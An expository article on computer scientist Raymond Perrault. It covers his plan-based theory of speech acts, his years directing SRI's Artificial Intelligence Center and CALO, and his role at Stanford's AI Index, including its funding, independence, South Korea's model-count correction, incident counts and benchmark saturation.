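# Raymond Perrault, SRI's Artificial Intelligence Center and the AI Index

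## Perrault's career and the SRI laboratory he directed

Charles Raymond Perrault is a computer scientist who works on how machines can interpret and produce human language. He studied mathematics at McGill University, took a doctorate in computer and communication sciences at the University of Michigan, and taught at the University of Toronto from 1974 to 1983. He then moved to SRI International, a non-profit research institute in Menlo Park, California, where he directed the Artificial Intelligence Center until 2017. The center is one of the oldest laboratories in the field, and it had to show its sponsors progress on particular systems. Since 2017 Perrault has helped to lead the AI Index, an annual Stanford report that gathers data on AI and tries to measure the progress of the whole field.

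The trustees of Stanford University founded SRI in 1946 as the Stanford Research Institute. It separated from the university in 1970, after protests against its military research during the Vietnam War. SRI does paid research for governments, companies and foundations, and brings the results to market through licences, products and spin-off companies (SRI, 2011). Its revenue in 2022 was about $410 million. In a contract laboratory, researchers write a proposal, a sponsor pays for a fixed period of work, and the group needs its next contract before the money runs out. The director mostly decides which sponsors to approach, whom to hire, how to divide people among projects, and when a result is ready for use outside the laboratory. Sponsors therefore help set the direction of research, and a success during a director's term may owe little to the director's own ideas.

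### Speech acts as steps in a plan

Perrault did the research that is most clearly his own in Toronto. The philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle had pointed out that people perform actions by speaking, such as requesting, promising, warning and informing. Philosophers call these speech acts. Perrault and two graduate students, Philip Cohen and James Allen, proposed to treat speech acts with the same methods that AI researchers used for planning physical actions. Those methods came from SRI, years before Perrault worked there. STRIPS, a planning system that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971, represents each action as an operator with preconditions, which must hold before the action, and effects, which the action adds to the planner's model of the world. The program plans backwards from the goal. It looks for an operator whose effect is the goal, makes that operator's unmet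 preconditions its new goals, and continues until every remaining precondition already holds.

In *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts*, Cohen and Perrault (1979) defined two speech acts in this form. The acts change what the speaker and hearer believe about each other.

| | REQUEST (speaker, hearer, act) | INFORM (speaker, hearer, proposition) |
|---|---|---|
| Ability precondition | The speaker believes that the hearer can do the act | The speaker believes the proposition |
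| Want precondition | The speaker believes that he or she wants to make the request | The speaker believes that he or she wants to inform the hearer |
| Effect | The hearer believes that the speaker believes that he or she wants the act done | The hearer believes that the speaker believes the proposition |

Neither effect includes obedience or agreement. A hearer can understand a request and still refuse it. Cohen and Perrault therefore added two steps to get from understanding to compliance. In CAUSE-TO-WANT, a hearer comes to want an act because she believes that the speaker wants it and that she can do it. In CONVINCE, she comes to believe a proposition because she thinks that the speaker believes it. Cohen and Perrault admitted that this makes persuasion far too easy. They also noted the bizarre consequence that a liar who sees that the hearer has accepted a lie could come to believe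 it too, because the hearer now does.

Suppose a planning program has the goal of getting John out of a room. The operator MOVE has the right effect. Its ability precondition, that John is in the room, already holds, but its want precondition, that John wants to move, does not. CAUSE-TO-WANT would make John want to move, provided he believes the program wants him to, and a REQUEST produces that belief, so the program makes a request. If it had believed that John was about to leave anyway, the want precondition would have held and the planning would have stopped without a request. Searle had needed a special condition to rule out such pointless requests. In the planning account, that condition follows from how rational agents act in general, whether or not they use language, and this is a good part of the case for the approach.

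Questions were harder. A question is a request to inform, but someone who plans an INFORM knows what she is going to say, while someone who asks Joe where Mary is does not know what Joe will say. She needs only to believe that Joe knows. The difference lies in the order of two symbols:

- JOE BELIEVE ∃x (Mary's location = x): Joe believes that Mary is somewhere.
- ∃x JOE BELIEVE (Mary's location = x): there is a particular place where Joe believes Mary to be.

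Cohen and Perrault wrote a new operator, INFORMREF, with a formula of the second form as its precondition, and another, INFORMIF, for yes/no questions. They also had to revise REQUEST to handle requests to make requests, such as "Ask Tom to tell me where the key is". Under the definition in the table, the planner has to know in advance what the go-between believes about Tom. The revised REQUEST requires only that the hearer can do the act. The go-between gets the missing belief from the request itself, since people who hear a request may assume that the speaker thought it could be done.

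Understanding an utterance means doing this reasoning in reverse, from the words to the plan behind them. Allen wrote a program that did this in the role of a clerk at a railway information booth. Perrault, Allen and Cohen gave the central example in their 1978 paper *Speech Acts as a Basis for Understanding Dialogue Coherence*. A passenger asks when the next train to Montreal leaves, and the clerk replies, "At 6:15 at Gate 7," though the passenger had not asked about the gate.

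The clerk can reason that the question is a request for the departure time, so the passenger probably wants to know it. People at a station booth nearly always want to board a train or meet one, and a departure time is useful for boarding. The clerk can therefore ascribe a plan to the passenger, which is to reach the right gate at the right time and get on. The clerk then searches that plan for obstacles, meaning goals that the passenger cannot easily reach without help. Here the obstacles are finding out the time and finding out the gate. A cooperative clerk adopts the passenger's goals and removes both obstacles in one reply. The same kind of search explains why "It's closed" is a helpful answer to someone looking for the nearest service station, and why directions alone would mislead.

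A year later, Allen and Perrault's *Plans, Inference, and Indirect Speech Acts* set out rules for interpreting a trickier question, "Do you know when the Windsor train leaves?" Taken literally, the traveller wants to know whether the clerk knows the departure time. Under one rule, the clerk can suppose that a person who wants to know whether something is true wants it to be true, so the traveller wants the clerk to know the time. The clerk must know the time to tell it, so the traveller plausibly wants the clerk to tell it. Telling the traveller the time would let him know it, so the clerk answers, "Yes, at 3:15." Because none of these steps is certain, the program ranked the possible conclusions and marked down any reading in which a person acts to bring about something he already believes is true.

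The chain fits two situations. The traveller may have expected only a yes or no, and the clerk was being helpful. Or the traveller may have intended the clerk to work through the chain, which would make the question an indirect request. A clerk who can't give the time can simply answer a literal question, but should give a reason if the traveller was asking for the time.

In *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts* (1980), Perrault and Allen reported that the program accepted simple English sentences and could handle every example in the paper, including six ways of asking for the salt. They acknowledged that the 1979 conditions on REQUEST and INFORM were at best necessary, not sufficient, and did not cover the speaker's wording. They also acknowledged that the theory covered beliefs and goals but not obligations or feelings, and that it assumed people draw every logical consequence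 of their beliefs. By the mid-1980s, researchers in the same school were arguing that a listener need not work out which speech act a speaker has performed, because the speaker's beliefs and goals already support the same inferences.

SRI's staff biography, *C. Raymond Perrault*, credits him and his students with the first applications of planning, plan recognition and speech act theory to problems in discourse. Cohen and Perrault, however, wrote that earlier papers by Bruce and Schmidt had inspired their approach. The Toronto group added exact definitions and set a demanding test for them. The operators had to combine into questions and third-party requests without requiring speakers to know things that real speakers do not.

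Cohen and Galescu (2023) write in *Eva* that decades of research on the theory produced few full-scale systems, with Allen's later work at the University of Rochester a notable exception. Their system, Eva, uses a neural language model to translate sentences into logical formulas and then reasons about the user's plan much as the railway clerk did. In their sample dialogue, a user who asks whether there are any vaccination centres nearby also gets the route to one. When the user asks why Eva needs to know her age, it finds in its stored plan that it has to establish whether she is eligible. Cohen and Galescu doubted that such inferences would emerge from machine learning alone, but language models now routinely handle indirect questions of this sort without hand-written operators. Eva's remaining advantage is that its explanations come from the same plan that produced its questions.

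### The AI Center under Perrault

Perrault joined SRI in 1983 and helped found Stanford's Center for the Study of Language and Information. According to SRI, he directed its AI Center from 1988 to 2017. Some accounts say he started in 1987, and *Ray Perrault*, a profile from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives his tenure as a round 30 years.

The laboratory was already two decades old when Perrault took it over. Charles Rosen had founded it in 1966, and it had become known for Shakey, a mobile robot that could break a command down into steps by itself. SRI's *Artificial Intelligence Center* also lists several other results: the A* search algorithm, STRIPS, the RANSAC method for fitting a model to noisy image data, the terrain viewer TerraVision, and FASTUS, which extracts information from text. Shakey, A*, STRIPS and RANSAC all came before Perrault reached SRI. TerraVision and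 FASTUS date from his years as director, but other people built them. SRI (2026) says he "oversaw" the work in natural language processing, agentic systems and machine learning during his term, which seems accurate.

The Center's research under Perrault included computer vision, language, machine learning, logical and probabilistic reasoning, planning and scheduling, and the design of user interaction. SRI lists bioinformatics, surveillance, virtual personal assistants and robotics as the main applications. The defence department was an important customer, and its research agency, DARPA, funded the Center's best-known project of the period, CALO. More than 11,000 users have licensed BioCyc, the Center's family of databases on genomes and metabolic pathways.

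Over the thirty years the Center's emphasis moved from reasoning with explicit symbols towards learning. In 1988 its reputation rested on search, planning and logic. CALO, a very large programme that began in 2003, aimed mainly at learning from a user. SRI now describes machine learning as a major focus of the Center, with symbolic reasoning kept for areas such as planning and bioinformatics and for hybrids with neural networks. It is hard to say how much of this shift was due to Perrault, because the whole field moved the same way, DARPA chose the subject of CALO, and SRI's current description is of the Center under Karen Myers, its present director.

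The spin-off companies are the Center's most visible commercial result. Apple bought Siri, Salesforce bought the calendar company Tempo AI, Yahoo bought Summly, and Redbrick Health bought Social Kinetics. The Chan-Zuckerberg Initiative bought a company called Meta, unrelated to Facebook's parent company. Kasisto, Vitrina AI, Pulse and Confidencial are more recent spin-offs. The acquisitions are decent evidence that the Center's technology found uses outside the laboratory, but they give little indication of how much SRI earned from it.

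### CALO and Siri

In July 2003 DARPA (2003) announced two five-year contracts under its Perceptive Assistant that Learns (PAL) programme. SRI received $22 million for the first phase of CALO, an assistant that would learn by working with its users and taking their advice, carry out routine tasks, and help when something unexpected happened. Its name recalls a Latin word for a soldier's servant. Carnegie Mellon University received $7 million for the first phase of RADAR, which would help managers with email, meetings, office space and quarterly reports.

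Accounts of CALO's size differ, partly because they count different things. SRI's *Artificial intelligence* gives $150 million over five years, with more than 300 researchers from 22 institutions, but the money was for PAL as a whole. PAL also paid for RADAR, so CALO's budget was less than $150 million. Adam Cheyer, the project's chief architect, told Red Herring (2006) that about 150 leading experts would take part, and called it the largest AI project DARPA had ever funded. DARPA's announcement named 20 subcontractors, including Stanford, MIT, Berkeley, Yale, Boeing's research division and the University of Rochester, where Allen had gone from Toronto. SRI's *75 Years of Innovation* describes PAL as a collaboration led by SRI, but DARPA's own office managed the programme and Carnegie Mellon held a separate contract.

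CALO's functions were organising email and files, preparing documents, following meetings, managing tasks, scheduling and allocating resources. As van Bergen (2017) points out in *An introduction to CALO*, this was a wider brief than RADAR's, and SRI's project website emphasised learning. The architecture had to combine components from several branches of AI: machine perception and language processing to take in what the user was doing, knowledge representation and reasoning to make sense of it, and machine learning to improve with use. Many different groups supplied the components, so integrating them was a separate job. SRI's *Girish Acharya* names the engineer responsible for it.

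One form of learning was from demonstration, in which a user carries out a procedure and the program tries to generalise it. People often leave out steps that they perform in their heads, so the program has to infer how the result of one visible action became the input of the next. Melinda Gervasio and Janet Murdock worked on this problem at SRI. An extract from their 2009 paper in Meta-Guide, an online bibliography, mentions an annual CALO test of how learning affected performance. This was sensible to measure because the project's claim was that CALO would improve through use, and an assistant can also perform well because of what its programmers built in. DARPA had also planned for the researchers to use the software while developing it.

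There is much less public information about how far CALO improved than about what it cost. According to SRI's biography of Perrault, the project's management team won DARPA's Award for Excellence by a Performer in 2007. The award strongly suggests that DARPA was satisfied, but it is weak evidence of how much the assistant learned.

People outside the field know of CALO mainly because of Siri. SRI says it drew on the CALO work to create Siri and spun it out as an independent company in 2007. Apple later bought the company and built the assistant into the iPhone's software. Stanford HAI makes a stronger claim, listing Siri among the technologies developed on CALO, which would make it an output of the project itself. Neither account identifies a component that passed from CALO to Siri, so SRI's more cautious wording is safer to adopt. The firmest link is Cheyer, who had been CALO's chief architect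 and founded Siri with Dag Kittlaus and Tom Gruber.

According to SRI, Perrault was co-principal investigator of CALO from 2002 to 2009. As such, he was one of the people responsible to DARPA for the research, and he directed the laboratory at the centre of it throughout. He shares credit for managing the project with the rest of the team that won the award. Cheyer was responsible for the architecture and Acharya for the integration, while several hundred people at SRI and elsewhere did most of the research. Credit for Siri belongs to its founders, and SRI's biography of Perrault does not mention it.

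Perrault also served as president of the Association for Computational Linguistics and of the International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). From 2001 to 2010 he was co-editor-in-chief of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. He is a fellow of the AI association AAAI and of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and IJCAI gave him its Donald E. Walker Distinguished Service Award in 2011.

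## How the AI Index began, who runs it and how it is made

The AI Index grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, which Stanford launched in December 2014. AI100 is meant to appoint a panel about every five years to assess the field and its effects on society. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research designed the study, and he and his wife Mary endowed it. Its first panel, of 17 experts, reported in September 2016 on how AI might change life in North American cities by 2030. *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) says AI entered daily life so quickly after the launch that the organisers had to cut short their planning. The paper describes the Index as a complement to the panels, with a report every year.

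Yoav Shoham, an emeritus professor of computer science at Stanford, conceived the Index and assembled its steering committee, according to Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field*. The first members included Perrault, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, then at MIT, and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI. Shoham thought people were "flying blind" when they discussed AI because they lacked data. Stanford News compared the new Index to gross domestic product and the S&P 500, which is a little misleading because each of those is a single number calculated by a fixed method, while the Index is a collection of separate statistics with no common unit.

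### The first report

The first edition came out at the end of 2017 and covered at least 18 measures of activity. Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017) distinguishes "how much" measures, such as conference attendance and venture capital, from "how good" measures, such as how well computers interpret images or prove theorems. The number of active AI startups had grown 14-fold since 2000, and venture capital investment six-fold. Enrolment in Stanford's introductory machine learning course had grown 45-fold in 30 years. These figures show that interest and investment grew rapidly, but they reveal little about what AI systems could do, and large multiples are easy to reach from a small base.

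The committee was fairly open about the gaps. Shoham said the report was still very centred on the United States and he wanted to add government and corporate investment to the venture capital figures. The report also discussed why AI and human performance are difficult to compare. A year later, Shoham, Perrault and colleagues (2018) wrote in *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report* that the first edition was heavily skewed towards North America because they had too few partners elsewhere. The skew mattered because 83% of the 2017 AI papers in Scopus, a large database of publications, came from outside the United States. The 2018 edition also had a section called "What's Missing?", in which experts suggested ways to make the Index more complete.

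### Perrault's titles

SRI says that Perrault has co-chaired the steering committee since 2017. The Index's own reports give a different history.

| Edition | Head of the committee | Perrault's title |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 and 2018 | Yoav Shoham | Member |
| 2019 | Yoav Shoham | Report coordinator |
| 2021 to 2024 | Jack Clark and Perrault | Co-director |
| 2025 | Yolanda Gil and Perrault | Co-director |
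| 2026 | Yolanda Gil and Perrault | Co-chair |

*The AI Index 2019 Annual Report* (Perrault, Shoham and colleagues, 2019) lists Perrault first in its citation and names him as report coordinator, but Shoham was still chair in December 2019. The next edition, Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2021 Report*, published in March 2021, lists Clark and Perrault as co-directors and Shoham as "founding director", so the change came between those two dates. Stanford HAI's *People of AI Index* dates Clark's time as co-chair from 2019, which would fit a handover just after the 2019 report. SRI's looser statement that Perrault has played a leading role since 2017 is also fair.

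The lists of contributors give a better idea than the titles of how much Perrault took part. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) lists him as a contributor to the introduction and all nine chapters, and Clark, his co-director, as a contributor to two chapters. In 2026 Perrault is again listed for every chapter, as is Gil, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California. The lists combine data, analysis, advice and commentary, so they don't show what Perrault wrote, but they suggest that he worked on the whole report and did more than sign the opening message. The editor-in-chief, Nestor Maslej in 2024 and Sha Sajadieh in 2026, is the first-named author.

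Perrault may have stepped down as co-chair since the 2026 edition. HAI's list of people names the co-chairs as Gil and Silvio Savarese, chief scientist of Salesforce's research division, and does not include Perrault. Stanford HAI's *AI Index*, the project's main web page, still lists him as co-chair. The list of people is probably newer, because it calls Savarese "chair-elect", a title the main page still gives to Gil.

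### Six problems of measurement

On 30 October 2019 the Index brought more than 150 experts to Stanford to discuss how to measure AI. They came from economics, law, statistics and human rights as well as computer science. In *Measurement in AI Policy*, Mishra, Clark and Perrault (2020) summarised more than 40 presentations and identified and organised six central problems, taking most of their examples from the speakers. Saurabh Mishra was the Index's project manager.

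1. What counts as AI? Susan Woodward of Sand Hill Econometrics asked whether AI companies are those that produce AI tools, those that use them, or both. Any total for the number of AI companies, or for investment in them, depends on the answer.
2. What counts as technical progress? Researchers usually compare systems by their scores on shared tests, and a system can score well without being good at the underlying task. Christopher Potts of Stanford gave the example of a program that has to complete the sentence "Father Chrostmas is also known as". A person notices the misspelling and answers "Santa Claus", but there was a reasonable chance that a language system of 2019 would get it wrong.
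3. How can researchers use publication data? A simple count gives a worthless paper the same weight as an important one. Microsoft researchers described a database that looks for predatory publishers in much the way that a search engine looks for spam, and marks down their importance however much they publish.
4. How can economists measure AI's effects on work and growth? Surveys of companies are slow and expensive, so some researchers use job advertisements as a proxy for the adoption of AI. An advertisement shows that a firm wants to hire someone, but the firm may need years to reorganise its work before it becomes more productive.
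5. How can anyone measure the effects on society? The 2019 Index reported that known uses of AI could help with about half of the 169 targets in the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. The workshop paper adds that there was little information on who was deploying such applications, or where.
6. How can anyone measure the risks of systems already in use? Marta Kosmyna of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots spoke about fully autonomous weapons. Governments classify information about their development, which makes it hard for outsiders to study them or inform the public.

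The definition of AI is the most basic of these problems, since it affects any count of papers, jobs or companies. It had already come up in the 2018 edition of the Index, where one chart of publications used a plain search for the term "Artificial Intelligence" and others used a set of keywords from the publisher Elsevier. Neither method is wrong, but a reader comparing the charts could mistake differences caused by the methods for real differences in AI publishing.

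The economist Susan Athey, who opened the workshop, also pointed out that researchers can't wait ten years to see whether a policy worked, so they need short-term measures that predict long-term outcomes. Some of the Index's statistics, such as conference attendance, don't obviously predict any long-term outcome. The 2019 edition did end each chapter with a short discussion of its measurement questions.

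### How the 2026 edition was made

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* has 423 pages and nine chapters, which cover research and development, technical performance, responsible AI, the economy, science, medicine, education, policy and public opinion. The steering committee has 18 members, including its two co-chairs. The seven staff are an editor-in-chief, a research manager, three affiliated researchers and two students; in 2024 there were 21. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, collaborated on the science chapter. The authors used ChatGPT and Claude to refine and copy-edit their drafts.

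Seven people can't collect most of the data for a report of this size. The 2026 edition thanks seven organisations for supplying it:

- Epoch AI, a research group, keeps the database of notable models.
- GitHub has data on open-source software projects.
- Lightcast collects job advertisements.
- LinkedIn has data on hiring and skills.
- Quid tracks investment in companies.
- McKinsey surveys companies about their use of AI.
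- Zeki has data on AI researchers and inventors.

The 2024 edition thanked 18 organisations, including several university centres and the Computing Research Association. Every supplier on the 2026 list except Epoch AI is a business. The Index also uses published studies and surveys, so the list understates the range of its sources. But the Index depends heavily on a few firms for its economic data.

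The committee directs the report and sometimes selects evidence for it. For example, a 2024 timeline from Stanford HAI showed the previous year's significant model releases "as chosen by the AI Index Steering Committee". The Index also makes some of its own estimates, and the 2024 edition put the computing cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 at $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra at $191 million. The Index's researchers also compared the tests that leading developers run for responsible AI.

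For much of its other data, the Index uses its suppliers' definitions as well as their numbers. Epoch AI decides which models are notable, and Lightcast decides which advertisements are for AI jobs. The wording of McKinsey's survey questions determines what counts as adoption. In the 2019 edition, 58% of the large companies surveyed had adopted AI "in at least one function or business unit", up from 47% a year earlier. A bank that used AI only to sort customer emails would count as an adopter, as would one that had rebuilt its whole business around AI. The committee can explain such a definition or look for another supplier, but it can't easily recalculate the figure. The Index's count of notable models from South Korea, which is based on Epoch AI's list, later needed correcting.

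### Is the Index independent?

The 2026 introduction points out that much of the data about AI comes from organisations with a stake in its success, and says that the Index "remains independent". Some of the people and companies behind the Index also have a stake in AI's success.

Five of the 18 committee members in the 2026 edition are affiliated with companies: Clark with Anthropic, James Manyika with Google, Juan Carlos Niebles with Salesforce, Shoham with AI21 Labs and Terah Lyons with the bank JPMorgan Chase. All of these companies except the bank develop AI models for sale. Manyika, Niebles and Shoham also have university affiliations. Clark's case was the most delicate, because he co-founded Anthropic and co-directed a report that compared its models with its competitors'. He is now an emeritus member, according to HAI's list of people, but if Savarese has become co-chair, an AI company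 executive again shares the leadership.

AI companies have paid for the work, too. AI100, Google, Microsoft and the Chinese news platform Toutiao funded the first edition. Mishra and colleagues thanked six sponsors of the Index in 2020: McKinsey, Google, OpenAI, Genpact, AI21 Labs and the accounting firm PwC. Three of these had people on the committee at around that time. Manyika was at McKinsey, Clark at OpenAI and Shoham at AI21 Labs. McKinsey also supplied data for the Index. Two of the current data suppliers, GitHub and LinkedIn, belong to Microsoft, which sells AI products.

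The Index also calls itself an independent initiative at HAI, but it is organisationally independent at most, because HAI's director James Landay, executive director Russell Wald and managing director of programs Vanessa Parli all sit on the committee.

The Index has a reasonable defence because it publishes the data behind its charts, names its suppliers and contributors, and lists committee members' employers. In VentureBeat's *AI Index 2019 assesses global AI research investment and impact* (2019), Shoham said the committee had set out "to be religious about the quality and objectivity of the data". The committee is broad enough that no single company dominates it. Stanford HAI (2026) announced six new members in January, five from universities and one from the Brookings Institution, a think tank. Since 2019 the Index has also offered an online tool for comparing countries that lets users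 weight each indicator themselves, so they need not accept the committee's own ranking.

Open data lets readers check a chart against the numbers behind it, but not how LinkedIn classified its members' skills or how Quid decided that a startup was an AI company. The Index has given better evidence of its independence by publishing findings that its members' employers would not have liked. In 2024, with Clark as co-director, it reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic mostly tested their models on different responsible AI benchmarks, which made the models' risks hard to compare. In 2026 Gil and Perrault wrote that leading laboratories were disclosing less, and that independent tests did not always confirm what developers reported.

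It is fair to call the Index independent in the sense that no company controls what it publishes, but some of the people who direct and fund it have an interest in the results. Any influence would be harder to detect in the choice of topics than in the figures, because readers can't see which topics the committee considered and left out.

### Use by governments

HAI wrote in the introduction to the 2024 edition that senior policymakers in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union had referred to the Index. It named three newspapers that had cited earlier reports, but did not name any particular official or policy document.

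The Index's contact with public bodies is better documented. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, presented the 2019 edition on its AI policy website in *Introducing the AI Index 2019 Report*. In 2020 the Index surveyed more than 140 readers from government, industry and academia. They were generally interested in comparing countries, so the 2021 edition had more data for this and a summary of national AI strategies. Public bodies have also supplied data, including the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Elham Tabassi, who joined the committee in 2026, used to lead NIST's AI Innovation Lab.

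Forecasters use the Index, and these links make it likely that officials read it too. But the links are weak evidence that it has changed any government's decision, because a statistic in a policy paper may have shaped the policy, or an official may have added it afterwards to support the policy.

Clark and the policy researcher Jess Whittlestone proposed in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) that governments build their own capacity to measure the capabilities and effects of AI systems. A public agency could have steady funding and legal powers to demand data, whereas the Index relies on sponsors and on what companies choose to share. But the agency would have its own interests, particularly when comparing its country with others.

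## What the Index's figures can show: model counts, incidents, benchmarks and forecasts

On 13 April 2026, the day the latest AI Index came out, South Korea's science ministry announced that the country ranked third globally for notable AI models, with five released in 2025. The minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said that government support for AI was "already producing results", according to The Korea Times' *Korea ranks 3rd globally in key AI models* (2026). Ten days later the ministry announced that Stanford would raise the count from five to eight. South Korea's count had been one in the 2025 edition and zero in the 2024 edition.

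| Edition and type of model | Year of release | South Korea | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, foundation models | 2023 | 0 | 109 | 20 |
| 2024, notable models | 2023 | Not shown | 61 | 15 |
| 2025, notable models | 2024 | 1 | 40 | 15 |
| 2026, notable models, first version | 2025 | 5 | 50 | 30 |
| 2026, notable models, revised | 2025 | 8 | 59 | 35 |

### A zero from a different database

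The zero that caused trouble in 2024 was South Korea's count of foundation models, very large models that can do many different tasks. Stanford HAI took the foundation model counts from Ecosystem Graphs, a community database run at Stanford, and its chart listed 14 countries and territories but not South Korea. The data on notable models in the same chapter came from Epoch AI. South Korea was missing from that chart too, but the chart showed only ten countries, and the lowest, Egypt, had two models, so a country with one model could have been left off.

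The ministry complained to Stanford through the South Korean consulate in San Francisco. Jang Yu-mi (2026) reports in ZDNet Korea's *Korean Models Omitted Again* that the ministry named existing models from Naver, LG, Samsung, Konan Technology and NCSoft. The count of zero was mostly due to a gap in the Ecosystem Graphs database. HAI had warned in a footnote that the database might underreport models from South Korea and China, and the same chapter estimated the training cost of HyperCLOVA, an earlier Naver model.

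Newspapers repeated the number without the footnote. In a column, *Where is our AI command center?*, the computer scientist Kim Ju-ho wrote that South Korea had no foundation model and had fallen behind the United Arab Emirates and Egypt. But Egypt appeared only in the chart of notable models, so the comparison mixed the two counts. A year later, The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Listed Among 'Notable AI Models'... Regains Pride but Faces Investment Decline* reported that South Korea's count had risen from zero to one with LG's EXAONE 3.5. This comparison is fair if the zero refers to Epoch AI's list, but not if it refers to the better-known count of foundation models.

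### How a model gets onto the list

Epoch AI's staff choose the notable models by hand. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* requires a model to meet at least one of these conditions:

- More than 5,000 citations.
- A training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater.
- More than a million monthly users.
- The best performance at the time on a task of genuine interest, usually on a recognised benchmark.
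- Historical significance equivalent to the other conditions.
- Similar importance in the judgment of Epoch AI's staff.

Based on the Index's estimate that Gemini Ultra cost $191 million to train, the cost threshold would be about $1.9 million, and it rises whenever someone trains a more expensive model. A country whose companies spend the same amount every year could therefore drop off the list without getting any worse at AI. The citation threshold is unclear, because Epoch AI's *AI Models* gives it as 1,000.

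Epoch AI finds new models by running an automated web search every week and following news coverage, benchmarks and releases from important laboratories. It tries to add the most prominent models within days, but less prominent ones can take months. This approach favours companies that are already famous. Epoch AI's coverage is best for language and vision, and probably worse for specialised areas such as audio generation. When Epoch AI studied the computing power behind Chinese models, it used its wider database because Chinese models had been less likely to count as notable.

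The Index then credits a model to a country if the paper introducing it has at least one author at an institution based there. A paper with authors in Seoul, Beijing and California adds one model to each of the three national totals. The rule is simple to apply, but it gives a country full credit for even a small part in a project, and the national totals add up to more than the number of models.

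Every model on the list counts equally. EXAONE Path 2.0, an LG model that analyses images of diseased tissue, adds one to South Korea's total, just as OpenAI's largest language model adds one to the US total.

### The correction of April 2026

The first version of Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* chapter (2026) used a copy of Epoch AI's database from 12 February. It included five South Korean models, four from LG and one from Naver. After the ministry and ZDNet Korea asked for a check, HAI updated the figures using a copy dated 22 April. The update added Upstage's Solar Open 100B, SK Telecom's A.X K1 and a model from NC AI that some reports call Baeki but DigitalToday (2026) calls VARCO.

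HAI updated the counts for every country, not only South Korea. The United States gained nine models (18%), China five (17%) and South Korea three (60%), and the order of the top three stayed the same. South Korea's third place is fairly secure, since no other country or territory on the chart has more than one model. Its exact count could still change, and the total is so small that a few late entries can greatly alter the growth rate.

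The database's total for 2025 rose by only 7, from 95 to 102, while the national totals on the chart rose by 18 altogether. The American total alone rose by more than 7. New models are unlikely to explain the whole increase in the national totals. Epoch AI probably also added or changed the countries of models it had already listed, and the rule on authors would count some models more than once.

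The late additions cause a bigger problem for comparisons between years. The 2024 edition had 89 notable models for 2023, and the 2026 edition has 119, a third more, because Epoch AI keeps adding older models. The latest year in any edition is likely to be incomplete, so it will tend to look weak beside earlier years. In the first version of the 2026 chapter, Stanford HAI reported that fewer notable models came out in 2025 than in 2024, with 95 against 98 in the chart. The figure for 2025 is 102 in the revised version, so the apparent decline was probably an effect of the lag. Stanford HAI still left in the sentence about a decline and the statement that releases fell in all major geographic areas.

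The revised edition also corrected a much larger error. The first edition said that a year of answering queries with OpenAI's GPT-4o might use more water than 12 million people need to drink, and the revised edition changed that figure to 1.2 million.

Corrections don't reach everyone who has used the original number. On 19 November 2026, seven months after the ministry's announcement, EconoTimes' *South Korea Targets Top-Three AI Status as Model Output Trails Rivals* (2026) still credited South Korea with five models. The ministry no longer wants to rely on corrections. Jang reports that a new AI policy centre, which opened in June, will collect data on South Korean models and supply it to foreign indexes. This should make South Korea's count more complete, but a country that lobbies for its models will then look better than one that built just as many and did not send in a list.

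The model counts are good evidence that the United States and China produce most of the prominent models and that companies, not universities, build nearly all of them. Industry's share was 91.6% in the first version and 91.2% in the revised one. The counts are poor evidence of small year-to-year changes, and they don't measure quality. Sha Sajadieh, the Index's editor-in-chief, told Kim Mi-jeong (2026) in ZDNet Korea's *Korea Needs More Specialised Models* that South Korean models had not yet reached the top of the global benchmarks that the Index follows. She also pointed out that the Index does not rank countries overall. South Korea, for instance, comes first in AI patents per person and fourth in industrial robot installations.

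The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (2026) reports that five of the eight models came from a government programme to develop South Korean foundation models. This is some evidence for the minister's claim about government support, but the count can't show whether the companies would have built similar models anyway.

### Two ways to count incidents

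The 2026 edition reports 362 AI incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The figures come from the AI Incident Database, where human editors review reports of harm or near-harm involving AI and group those about the same event. The OECD's separate monitor uses software to find incidents in news coverage. It found 435 in its busiest month, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025.

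The two projects search for incidents and define them differently, so neither total is wrong. An automated system can scan far more articles than a few editors can read, but it is more likely to count the same event twice or include an article that only discusses a risk. Editors can check the details of each case, but their total depends partly on how many reports people send in and how much time the editors have. Putting the two series on one chart, or switching from one to the other halfway through a trend, would be a mistake.

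A rise in either count need not mean a similar rise in harm. If the number of people using AI doubled in a year while recorded incidents rose by 55%, incidents per user would fall by more than a fifth. AI use did grow quickly over this period, and by the Index's estimate generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years. Journalists also write more about AI than they used to, so an event that nobody would have reported in 2022 may now reach a database. And each incident counts equally, whether a chatbot gave an embarrassing answer or someone died.

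The counts can also leave out harm. A person whom a hiring program wrongly rejects may never learn that AI was involved, and a company that finds a fault in its own system has little reason to tell a newspaper. If such cases are becoming more common, the true rise could be larger than 55%. The figures are reasonable evidence that people are documenting more AI incidents, but weak evidence of how much harm AI causes or how the risk to each user is changing.

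A commentary on the Index from Fudan University, which dates the 362 incidents to 2026, cites the rise as evidence that more regulation has not led to effective control of risks. Testing that claim would require comparing similar uses of AI with and without the regulation, which a worldwide total doesn't allow. More regulation could even raise the count by requiring companies to report incidents.

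### Saturated benchmarks and missing results

Benchmarks have a different weakness. Once the best systems get nearly everything right, a benchmark is saturated and no longer distinguishes between them. The 2026 edition charts scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American school students, on which four leading commercial models scored between 91.3% and 95.7%. The competition has 30 questions, so the gap between the first and the fourth is little more than one question. Errors in a benchmark's questions or answers can matter as much as a gap of that size.

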